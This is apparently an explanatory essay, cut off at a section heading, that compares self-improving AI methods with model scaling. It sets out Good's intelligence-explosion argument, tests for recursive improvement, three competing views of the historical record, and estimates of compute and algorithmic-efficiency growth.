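# Whether self-improving AI methods have kept pace with the scaling of models

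## What is being compared, and what "keeping pace" means

Self-improving artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that finds ways to make an AI system better, whether that system is itself, a successor or another model. Researchers have proposed such methods since the 1960s and have built many of them. But most of the measured progress in AI since about 2012 came from scaling, in which people train larger models on more data with more computing power, using methods that people designed. Whether self-improvement has kept pace with scaling depends partly on what "kept pace" means.

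### How people train a model, and what scaling adds

Almost every leading AI system is a neural network, a program built from layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. A large model has billions of weights, which start out random. During training, a computer gives the model an example, such as a stretch of text with the next word hidden, compares the model's prediction with the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. It then repeats this with the next example. The rule for shifting the weights is the optimizer, and the arrangement of the units is the architecture. People usually design both, and the computer finds only the weights.

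The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of building an AI system. The first is pre-training, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adapts the model to its uses. One common technique is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs, identified either by people or by automatic checks, such as whether code runs or a sum is right. Developers often add a scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools around a language model that let it act as an agent by making plans, running programs, searching the web and keeping notes. A better scaffold can improve the whole system without changing the model's weights.

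Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scaling raises it because a larger model does more arithmetic on each example, and more data means more examples. A larger model can also learn more patterns, and more data contains more patterns to learn, so the model's predictions improve. According to the Safety Report, larger training runs produced most of the past decade's advances, while recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. This longer computation happens after training, so it falls outside scaling as defined here.

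A model's capability depends on algorithmic efficiency as well as computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In an example on programmer Simon Willison's blog, a model takes 100 units of compute to train, and somebody finds a method that is four times as efficient. The developer can then train the same model with 25 units, or use all 100 to train a model that would previously have taken 400.

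People have raised effective compute in two ways, by buying more chips and by inventing better methods. An AI system that discovers a better optimizer raises algorithmic efficiency, so it competes most directly with human researchers doing the same work, and only indirectly with spending on chips. Comparisons of "self-improvement" with "scaling" often overlook this and credit scaling with gains that came from human inventions.

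Capability is harder to measure than compute. The usual measure is a capabilities index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests). The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is the best known. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has its own version.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic reason to expect a great deal from self-improvement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people could, that machine would be better still at design, and so on. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He also guessed that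 the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones.

The argument shows that each machine could build a better one, but not how much better or how soon, so it does not justify the word "unquestionably". If each generation is 10% better at design but each improvement is 20% harder to find than the last, the process slows down, even though every machine surpasses its maker. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection in economic terms. They argue that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop has to wait for something the machines cannot supply, such as chips, data or human judgement.

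*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good's idea concerns a feedback process in technological development, and that this process can run through a laboratory full of people, AI agents, automatic tests and computers. Evidence about self-improvement can therefore come from a company's rate of progress as well as from the behaviour of a single program that edits its own code, which is what readers sometimes take Good to be describing.

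### Four families of self-improving method

Programs that rewrite their own rules are the oldest family of self-improving methods and the closest to the popular picture of self-improving AI. The famous early example is Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, which worked by rules of thumb and could alter them. The strictest version, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, is theoretical. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an agent that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only if it can first prove that the change is beneficial. Current versions are mostly language-model agents that edit their own scaffolds.

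Automated design fits the term "self-improving" only loosely, because the program that searches and the network it improves are usually separate. In neural architecture search, a program proposes network designs, trains and tests each one, and uses the scores to choose what to try next. A learned optimizer is a trained network that replaces the hand-written rule for updating another model's weights. These methods still belong in the comparison because they automate design work that researchers would otherwise have to do.

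In a third family of methods, models learn from their own play or output. A chess program can play against itself and train on the games. A language model can write many attempted solutions to mathematics problems, a checker can discard the wrong ones, and developers can train the model on the rest. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a closely related method in which developers train a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones faster. These methods all change the model's weights but usually not its code.

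Finally, there are AI systems that do AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides this research roughly into scientists' tasks (forming hypotheses, designing experiments, deciding which ideas deserve computing time) and engineers' tasks (writing code, fixing bugs, building datasets). It uses "automation" for any use of AI that speeds up the work, from modest help to a process run entirely by AI systems. One employee of a leading AI company told the workshop that they had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have made unaided. This is assisted rather than autonomous research, because a person still chose what to build.

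In ordinary training, a computer finds the numbers that make a model better, but people fix the architecture, the optimizer, the data and the goal, so it doesn't count as self-improvement here. If it did, every neural network would be self-improving and there would be nothing to compare. Self-play is a borderline case, since people design the training procedure while the model supplies the examples. Every family of self-improving methods also uses computing power, and more of it allows more games or more candidate designs, so people can scale up a self-improving method too.

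### Improvement and recursive improvement

If an AI program finds a layout that makes computer chips run 10% faster, and its owners manufacture those chips and run the program on them, the program will finish its searches sooner. But it won't have become better at finding faster layouts. It will still try as many layouts per discovery as before, and it will already have made some of the easy discoveries.

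Improvement is recursive when each improved system is also better at producing the next improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* traces this definition to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, for whom recursive self-improvement increases a system's capacity to improve as well as its performance at a task. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), on robots, distinguishes between whether the system acts better and whether the new training procedure trains it better.

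Usage elsewhere is inconsistent, as Cunningham and colleagues complain. Some writers call any technology that contributes to its own improvement recursive, which would cover nearly every technology. At the other extreme, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) applies the term only to a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet".

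*From Grind to Grasp*, by Sunehag (2026) of Google DeepMind, gives a more useful criterion, because one could in principle measure it. The criterion is based on the work, roughly the computation, that a system needs to produce an improvement. A round of development shows recursive gain if the old system helped make the new one and the new one can then make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger improvement with the same work. A chain of such rounds is recursive improvement.

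A "comparable" improvement is one of the same size, measured from the new system's starting point. Suppose system A scores 50 on a benchmark and uses 1,000 hours of computing to build system B, which scores 60. The test for recursive gain is how many hours B needs to build a system as far ahead of B as B is ahead of A. If B needs 800 hours, the round shows recursive gain. If it needs 1,500, further progress has become harder, even though B is the better system. Building another 60-point system in ten hours would prove little, because B already contains the results of A's work. Whether 60 to 70 is the same size of step as 50 to 60 depends on the benchmark, and two reasonable scales can lead to opposite conclusions.

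Improvements of a fixed size must also run out. A job that takes 1,000 computing steps can be shortened by one whole step at most 999 times, so a longer chain needs bigger improvements or more outside information. In Sunehag's own modest example, a program looks up words in an unsorted catalogue and sorts the entries into groups as it goes, so that each search leaves behind an index that shortens the next one. If the sorting is undone, the saving disappears. The program meets the criterion over a limited series of searches but is clearly not Good's explosion, which shows that a recursive gain can be real and still too small or too narrow to matter.

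A system's rising performance does not by itself show recursive self-improvement, because the system may be repeatedly applying the same unimproved procedure. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that repeated optimization alone is not enough to establish it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes having the system revise its improvement procedure, then comparing the old and revised procedures under the same conditions to see which produces better updates. Both procedures must have equal resources and the same starting system. Otherwise, the later updates may look better only because they used more computing or because the revised procedure started with a stronger model.

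### Three tests

"Keeping pace" with scaling can mean three things, and people who disagree about the record often mean different ones. A self-improving method passes the *replacement test* if it could match the gains from scaling alone while training compute is held fixed. It passes the *contribution test* if, alongside scaling, it supplies a sizeable share of the gains developers actually make. It passes the *acceleration test* if it makes progress faster than it would otherwise have been.

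A hypothetical company shows how these can differ. Its effective compute has grown sixfold a year for several years, with fourfold growth from larger training runs and 1.5-fold from better methods devised by its researchers (4 × 1.5 = 6). This year the researchers move to other projects, and an automated search replaces them and finds improvements also worth 1.5-fold.

The search fails the replacement test badly. If the company had bought no extra computing, effective compute would have grown 1.5-fold instead of sixfold. The search passes the contribution test if a fifth of the year's growth counts as sizeable. The factors multiply, so each one's share of growth depends on its logarithm, and log 1.5 divided by log 6 gives the search about 23%. It fails the acceleration test because growth is sixfold, the same as before.

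If the researchers stay and the search adds its 1.5-fold gain to theirs, effective compute grows ninefold a year (4 × 1.5 × 1.5) and doubles about every 3.8 months instead of every 4.6. The search then passes the acceleration test, even though its share of the total growth falls to about 18%. Neither version requires the search program to get better at searching from one year to the next, so passing the contribution or acceleration test does not prove recursive improvement.

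The calculations so far leave out the compute that any search uses. If the company used 100 units of compute on trial runs and 400 on the final model, it could instead have used all 500 on the model. With the 1.5-fold improvement, the 400 units do the work of 600, so the net gain in that first year is 600 against 500, or 1.2-fold. Later models can reuse the discovery without repeating the search, so the verdict can depend on how many years one counts.

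Progress can also speed up while each improvement takes more total work. Sunehag shows how by counting human and machine work separately. If an improvement needs ten days of a laboratory's human effort and four days of machine time, and the two can overlap completely, it takes ten days. If AI agents then halve the human effort to five days and double the machine time to eight, the improvement takes eight days. Cutting the human effort further would save no time, because the machines have become the bottleneck.

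Passing the acceleration test is therefore a lower bar than self-sustaining acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues define as AI systems alone being able to keep speeding up AI progress, without growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. The invented company falls far short of this. Its growth rose from sixfold to ninefold and stayed there, and it still had to quadruple its computing power every year.

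## Three views of the record

People who know this history well disagree about what it shows. Some think self-improving methods have had decades to succeed and have lagged behind scaling (the lag view). Others think developers absorbed the self-improving methods that worked into the ordinary training of large models, so the two were never competing (the absorption view). Still others think the history before about 2025 is poor evidence either way, because AI systems were not yet good enough at AI research to add much to it (the threshold view). Some people hold parts of more than one view.

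### The lag view

The most careful case for the lag view is *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026). Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped to build language models, expects AI models to become central to building their successors and progress to be rapid for a year or more. He doubts only that the gains will compound. "Lossy" means that something is lost at each pass, as when someone photocopies a photocopy. He thinks the trend will look, in retrospect, closer to a straight line than to an exponential.

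Lambert argues that recursive self-improvement can take off only if three conditions hold: the loop is closed, so that models can keep producing better models; each new model yields a bigger improvement than the last did; and the loop keeps running without losing efficiency. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three.

Some of the friction arises because AI can automate only a narrow range of research. An agent can run experiments all night to lower a model's loss, its average error on test data, because it can easily check whether that one number fell. But people don't always find a model with a lower loss more useful. Developers also have to improve many abilities at once without harming others, and Lambert attributes over 90% of the difficulty of good post-training to the last 1 to 3% of performance. For example, an automated search that scores only mathematics will keep a change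 that adds two points in mathematics but makes the model's writing slightly worse in a way that no benchmark captures.

Lambert's earlier essay, *State of play of AI progress* (2025), gives an example of what such a search might miss. While building the Tülu 3 models, Lambert's team found that a small set of machine-written examples of following instructions also improved the models' mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find and contrasts such work with Go, which DeepMind's AlphaGo program learned to play far better than any person. Unlike Go, which has a fixed board and a clear winner in every game, AI research is open-ended and often has no clear score.

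Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, describes two other sources of friction. Running more agents in parallel brings diminishing returns because they increasingly repeat one another's work. Building a strong model also depends on scarce resources and politics, which AI can do much less to speed up.

Apart from this friction, further progress takes steeply increasing amounts of compute. Scaling laws, the empirical formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data and training compute, are power laws, so each further cut in the loss multiplies the compute required. For instance, if loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, cutting it by 10% takes about eight times as much compute, and cutting it by another 10% takes eight times as much again. AI that made research much more productive might therefore only keep progress at its old pace, which is roughly what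 Lambert expects. Self-improvement would then pass the contribution test but fail the acceleration test.

Lambert's remaining premise is that progress has followed computing power too closely to be self-reinforcing. The 2025 essay proposes testing this by looking at the share of chips that AI companies give to research. If progress were self-reinforcing, companies would put research ahead of paying customers, so a falling share would count against the idea. Lambert cites Meta, which used 16,000 of its 400,000 chips, or 4%, to train Llama 3. This share is a useful but weak indicator, because a company that gives its customers too little computing power may not be able to pay for next year's chips.

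In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025), a management scholar at the University of Tunis, gives the bluntest version of the lag view, counting "exactly zero instances" of sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's paper. In El Louadi's account, every experiment designed to produce it brought modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off. People conceived every major architectural advance of 2023 to 2025. Even when developers let programs evolve or play against themselves, people chose what the programs could change and what counted as success. El Louadi concludes that companies have made progress by using resources that people control.

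El Louadi also argues that a working self-improvement loop should make each improvement cheaper, and that the opposite has happened. Yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached the top, whatever was happening to the cost of progress. The count of zero is stronger evidence, though it uses a strict standard that excludes every case in which AI and people shared the work.

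A reader who disagreed with Lambert's 2025 essay may have found the main weakness in the lag view. Lambert was answering *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI research speeds up many times over. The reader pointed out that the forecasters expected research to become only about five times as fast once AI did all the coding (the reader's own guess was three). Their 25-fold figure depended on AI that beats people at all of AI research, including the messy work with data and the search for new approaches. If AI can learn that work too, its messiness would only delay the acceleration. Lambert doubts that AI will learn it soon. In September 2026 Lambert could imagine AI soon making the cycle of designing and testing experiments ten times faster, but not speeding up how hypotheses are formed in the same way, and said that an imaginative, foundational breakthrough by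 AI would be a reason to reconsider.

### The absorption view

The essay most often cited in favour of scaling over cleverness is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, the most effective methods by a large margin have been general ones that can use more computation. Researchers who treat the supply of computation as fixed try to improve results by building human knowledge into their programs, which helps at first. But computation keeps getting cheaper. In only slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more of it becomes available, and general methods that can use it overtake the specialised ones.

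Sutton gives four examples of the lesson, which he calls "bitter" because researchers had to watch other methods outperform their own insights. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs containing knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes with neural networks that had few built-in assumptions.

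In Sutton's examples, the methods that lost relied on built-in human knowledge. Sutton thinks search and learning can go on using more computation without limit, and most self-improving methods are one or the other, so the lesson is not a verdict against them. The essay names self-play as important in Go. EURISKO, however, started from rules of thumb that a person had written, so the lesson might count against it as hand-built knowledge or for it as a search.

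Sutton's essay says people should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover how the world works, and leave the discovering to the machine. People would still design the meta-methods. Other writers go further and say that machines should find those too. The computer scientist Jeff Clune made a prediction of this kind in 2019. More recently, the newsletter essay *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* (2026) describes AI research as another craft that will give way to scalable methods. If this view is right, the bitter lesson implies that self-improvement will succeed once there is enough computing power for it.

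In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind caution that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic problem, including chess, however much computing power it gets. A chess program needs good ways of judging a position so that it can ignore most of the possible moves. Progress therefore requires both more computing power and better search methods, and it makes little sense to credit either one alone.

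That is close to the central claim of the absorption view, which rests on the premises that self-improving methods do better with more computing power and that scaling has come to depend on these methods. Genewein and colleagues list several that developers already use: neural architecture search, automated tuning of training settings, AI help with chip design, and programs that generate a sequence of suitably difficult tasks for another program to learn from. They regard these as weak forms of recursive improvement, in which people still take part. Similarly, in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity describes using AI to improve AI as a long-standing practice in the field.

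Training data is the strongest case. Genewein and colleagues report an estimate that developers will exhaust the supply of high-quality text later this decade, so bigger models will need another source of data. Models can supply some of it, because they give better answers when they have more time to reason, and developers can train the next model on those answers. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that this is already happening. They also warn that naively training a model on its own output repeatedly can make it worse, so developers need a way to pick out the good answers.

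*Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry worth about $10 billion that makes practice environments for reinforcement learning. Each environment contains a realistic task, the files and software needed to do it, and a way of scoring the result. AI companies buy them by the thousand, and AI agents now help with every part of the process. A company that trains a larger model on these environments is both scaling and using AI to improve AI, so it may make little sense to credit the better model to only one of the two.

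The absorption view cannot be tested if it counts every successful self-improving method as part of scaling by definition, because no result could then show that self-improvement had outpaced scaling. To make it testable, its proponents have to predict that self-improving methods gain when developers add computing power and stall when they don't. They also have to accept that researchers can sometimes measure the contributions of scaling and self-improvement separately, for example by training two models of the same size, one with machine-made data and one without.

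### The threshold view

The threshold view is older than large language models. In a 2007 paper that Lambert quotes, Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", an AI designed to understand and modify itself. He expected it to begin benefiting from this design only once it had some intelligence to work with, and to achieve true recursive self-improvement later still. The theory therefore predicts that a weak program will fail to improve itself.

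Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, explained how a small change could matter so much. The essay was part of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson in which EURISKO also came up. Its main example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The average number of further splits that each split causes is called *k*. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. The team stacked uranium and graphite in layers, and Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th layer in place and the control rods far enough out, *k* rose to 1.0006, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes.

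A thousand splitting atoms become about 400,000 after 10,000 rounds when *k* is 1.0006, but would have dwindled to two or three if *k* had been 0.9994. Someone who had watched the first 56 layers go on and expected one more to make little difference would have been badly wrong. For AI, the counterpart of *k* is the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky expected an AI's growth to change sharply when it became able to do AI theory for itself.

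Yudkowsky admitted that his analogy between a self-improving AI and a nuclear chain reaction is inexact. Uranium atoms split in the same way every time, whereas a program can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to keep finding new ones. A commenter on the essay also objected that Fermi could predict from theory which layer of his pile would make the reaction self-sustaining, while Yudkowsky had no comparable theory of AI.

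The analogy also helps the other side, because a loop with *k* below 1 can still do a great deal. If each improvement leads on average to half of another, then 100 improvements by people lead to 50 more, then 25, and so on, for a total of 200. If *k* is 0.9, the total is 1,000. So AI could multiply the output of human researchers tenfold and still stop improving if they stopped working. The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks something like this is happening now. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to keep itself going.

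Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a lower threshold, the point at which AI can do a large part of the work of AI research. It dates this change using the company's own experience. From 2021 to 2023, its staff wrote their code and documents by hand, and then they began copying short pieces of code from chatbots. From 2025, agents could write and edit whole files, and now they run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. On this account, there should be little self-improvement before 2025, because people directed every step until then.

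Anthropic argues that this work matters even though people still choose which problems to pursue. It says big ideas, such as the Transformer (the architecture of today's leading models), come years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and AI is good at that. So even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, people can hand over almost everything else and steer far more work than before. Anthropic calls the result "compounding acceleration".

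The premises do not justify going as far as "compounding". Suppose choosing a direction takes 5% of the work and AI does the other 95% instantly. The job then takes a twentieth of the time, which is an enormous speed-up, but no further improvement in AI's share of the work can shorten it. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic cites it and adds that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at the company. To exceed the limit, AI would have to learn to choose directions well. Anthropic thinks it may, since AI systems have learned other elusive skills, such as explaining why a joke is funny, after failing at them for some time. It also allows that judgement may not improve with scale, and that shortages of chips or energy may stop progress first, though it considers such a stall unlikely.

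El Louadi objects to the threshold view on the grounds that scaling laws run smoothly across more than six orders of magnitude of compute. This is weak evidence against a threshold, because researchers usually fit a scaling law by keeping the training method roughly fixed and varying the size of the model, the data and the compute. If an AI system finds a better method, the new method has its own curve, and the old curve stays as smooth as before. El Louadi's chart of actual progress couldn't have shown a speed-up from better methods either, because El Louadi calculated the line by feeding the growth in compute through a scaling law.

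A claimed threshold can be tested only if it has a date, because otherwise any failure can be explained by saying that AI hasn't reached it yet. If the date is about 2025, progress should have sped up since then by more than the growth in computing power can explain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recently estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of help from AI. But *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted what METR considered its most useful evidence.

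In a milder version of the threshold view, each self-improving method has its own threshold. Lambert, a leading holder of the lag view, says in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training that machine-made data became useful for post-training only when models as capable as GPT-4 arrived. Weaker models such as Llama 2 were too unreliable. The method clearly started to work because the models got better, but it did not set off an explosion.

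### Where the views part

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, proposed that each side write down how much further improvement it expects from a given investment in improvement, and which possibilities it thinks history has already ruled out. Few people have done so. The predictions below follow from the premises of each view, but not everyone who holds a view would accept all of them.

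| Question | Lag view | Absorption view | Threshold view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has driven mainstream progress since 2012? | More computing power, and methods that people devised | Computing power together with methods that people and machines found, often hard to separate | Computing power and human ideas until about 2025, then a growing contribution from AI |
| Why did the early self-modifying programs stall? | They used up the improvements that their designers' framework allowed, as later programs will | They had little computing power and relied on hand-written knowledge | They understood too little to invent new kinds of improvement |
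| Does automated design beat human design at equal cost? | Seldom, and by small margins | Yes, where computing power is plentiful and success is easy to score | Not by blind search, but increasingly once capable models propose the designs |
| Were learning to learn and self-training rivals of scaling? | Yes, and their gains levelled off while scaling continued | No, they became part of it and improve with scale | They could not rival it until models were good enough to teach themselves |
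| Do gains build up when an agent rewrites its own code? | For a round or two, followed by a plateau | For as long as computing power and a reliable score hold out | For longer with each more capable underlying model |
| Has AI assistance sped up AI development? | It has sped up many tasks, but overall progress only a little | Yes, though growth in computing power accounts for part of the change | Yes, from about 2025 and by a growing amount |
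| Could a speed-up continue without more computing power? | No, because friction and rising costs would end it | Not for long, because searching and training both need more | Possibly, if each improvement leads to at least one more of similar size |

All three views can explain why EURISKO stalled, so the stall is not evidence for one over the others. A more informative test would be to put a stronger model into an otherwise unchanged self-improving program. The threshold view predicts that the program will keep improving for more rounds than before. If it starts from a higher score but levels off just as soon, the lag view explains the result better.

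## How fast has mainstream progress been, and what drove it?

Testing any of the three views requires knowing how fast effective compute has grown, how much of that growth came from larger training runs, and who found the better methods behind the rest. Epoch AI has measured the growth of training compute fairly well. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary much more, partly because researchers use the term to mean different things.

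### Growth in training compute

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold a year, which is narrow for this subject. Among the top five models, the total growth is about 10,000-fold.

Most of the growth in training compute came from spending. The cost of training a leading model has risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49% a year. Together, these would increase compute about 5.2-fold a year, close to the growth that Epoch AI reports. Developers have spent the money on running chips for longer as well as buying more of them, and Epoch finds that training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year.

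The fivefold figure is an average since 2020 and may not describe 2026 well. Companies have published little about their training compute since 2024. In July 2026, the largest training run Epoch knew of was still Grok 4's, which was a year old and used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Yet capabilities have risen faster. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in September 2024. Since then, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Anthropic's own index has also risen faster since October 2025.

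### Efficiency as what is left over

Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. Cunningham and colleagues explain that researchers usually estimate how much extra compute alone should have raised capability, and count the rest of the gain as efficiency. Economists measure productivity the same way, as the growth in output that extra workers and machines don't account for.

*The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (Anson Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) describes two ways to estimate how fast training efficiency has improved. One is to pick a level of capability, plot the training compute of each model that reached it, and measure how quickly the compute required fell over time. This method needs few assumptions, but there are usually only a few models to plot, and the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth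 of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would rise 244-million-fold in a year.

The other way is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho and colleagues did this for hundreds of language models in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) and found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. The 95% interval, which they have since recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Their analysis also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill objected that this is false and could bias the result, since the developers with the most chips may also have the best methods. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating and accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

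The leftover also includes things other than better algorithms, such as compute that nobody counted. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, kept 97% of the capability of the larger BERT model with 3% of the training compute, because it learned from BERT's outputs. The saving is much less impressive if one includes the compute used to train BERT.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates that cover all of a model's development, including post-training, tend to exceed threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of 3.5-fold a year by Whitfill and two co-authors, which Ho's table of the same literature lists as threefold. Ho's own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold, though Ho says the guess could change from one day to the next.

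Post-training accounts for part of the gap. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on difficult science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute, although they cost more to run. The choice of measure accounts for another part. Developers work hard to raise benchmark scores, so efficiency measured by benchmarks can grow faster than efficiency measured by loss on ordinary text.

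The best-documented single case gives a lower figure. Since May 2024, volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun have competed to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, always on eight chips of the same type. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019, when OpenAI trained GPT-2, and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

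But this is a fall in time, not in compute. METR (2026), in an April analysis of the speedrun, traces the figure to Whitfill and notes that it includes techniques that let a chip do the same arithmetic faster. Whitfill and Hans Gundlach, a researcher at MIT, both estimate that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or between 27 and 41 over seven years.

Andrej Karpathy, who maintains another reproduction of GPT-2, put the cost of training GPT-2 at $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 in January 2026 (quoted in Willison 2026). That is a 600-fold fall, or about 2.5-fold a year, which happens to match the earlier figure. Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* that the price of computation fell about tenfold between 2019 and 2024. Removing that leaves a 60-fold fall, or about 1.8-fold a year.

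How much of mainstream progress came from scaling depends heavily on which of these rates is right. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and efficiency accounts for 41% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. With the same growth in training compute, efficiency's share would be 20% if it grew 1.5-fold a year and 59% if it grew tenfold. These calculations treat efficiency and compute as separate causes, which they may not be.

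### A few changes that pay off at large scale

The estimate by Ho and colleagues implied that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for that gain one invention at a time.

Researchers began with a small modern Transformer and replaced its parts with older versions, such as an earlier optimizer or method of representing word order. After each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer parts had reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Their savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual savings, including those from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for improvements the researchers could not test, the total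 stayed below 100-fold.

To test whether the savings grow with scale, Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to about 29 million weights, and plotted loss against compute. Some loss is unavoidable because no model can predict text perfectly. The rest fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for Transformers.

Because of this small difference in exponents, a Transformer needs compute proportional only to *C* to the power 0.72 (0.067/0.093) to match an LSTM trained with compute *C*. The saving therefore grows as *C* to the power 0.28, nearly doubling with each tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, the saving was about eightfold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one. Undoing the main refinements made to the Transformer since 2017 hardly changed the slope, so their benefit stayed about the same at every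 size.

The other change that helped at scale was a better way to divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that developers put most of any increase in compute into model size. Under their formula, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. Following the older advice wastes more compute as the largest training runs grow.

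Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to 2023 compute budgets and estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, a 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla correction, and a 2.6-fold gain from changes whose benefit does not depend on scale. These multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. The 22,000-fold estimate is still 6.5 times larger.

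Progress was slower for small models. Gundlach's later post gives 1.58-fold a year for training runs of about 10¹⁸ operations. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the research as showing about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Their frontier figure is somewhat higher than the paper's current one of 2.1.

Measured efficiency can therefore rise without any new inventions. If a company trains the same type of Transformer every year and increases only the compute, its efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage widens with scale, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. So some of what earlier studies counted as a steady flow of new ideas may have come from scaling up two old ones.

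The 3,360-fold total is uncertain. The final experiments took three days on eight chips, and the estimate extrapolates their results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. If the gap between the two slopes is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even when the curves still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations. More careful tuning of LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. The finding that two changes account for most of the gain is more robust, since it holds under all of these adjustments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an explanation for the pattern that is unrelated to the nature of algorithms, which is that researchers expected compute to keep growing and so looked for methods that would use it.

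### Better data

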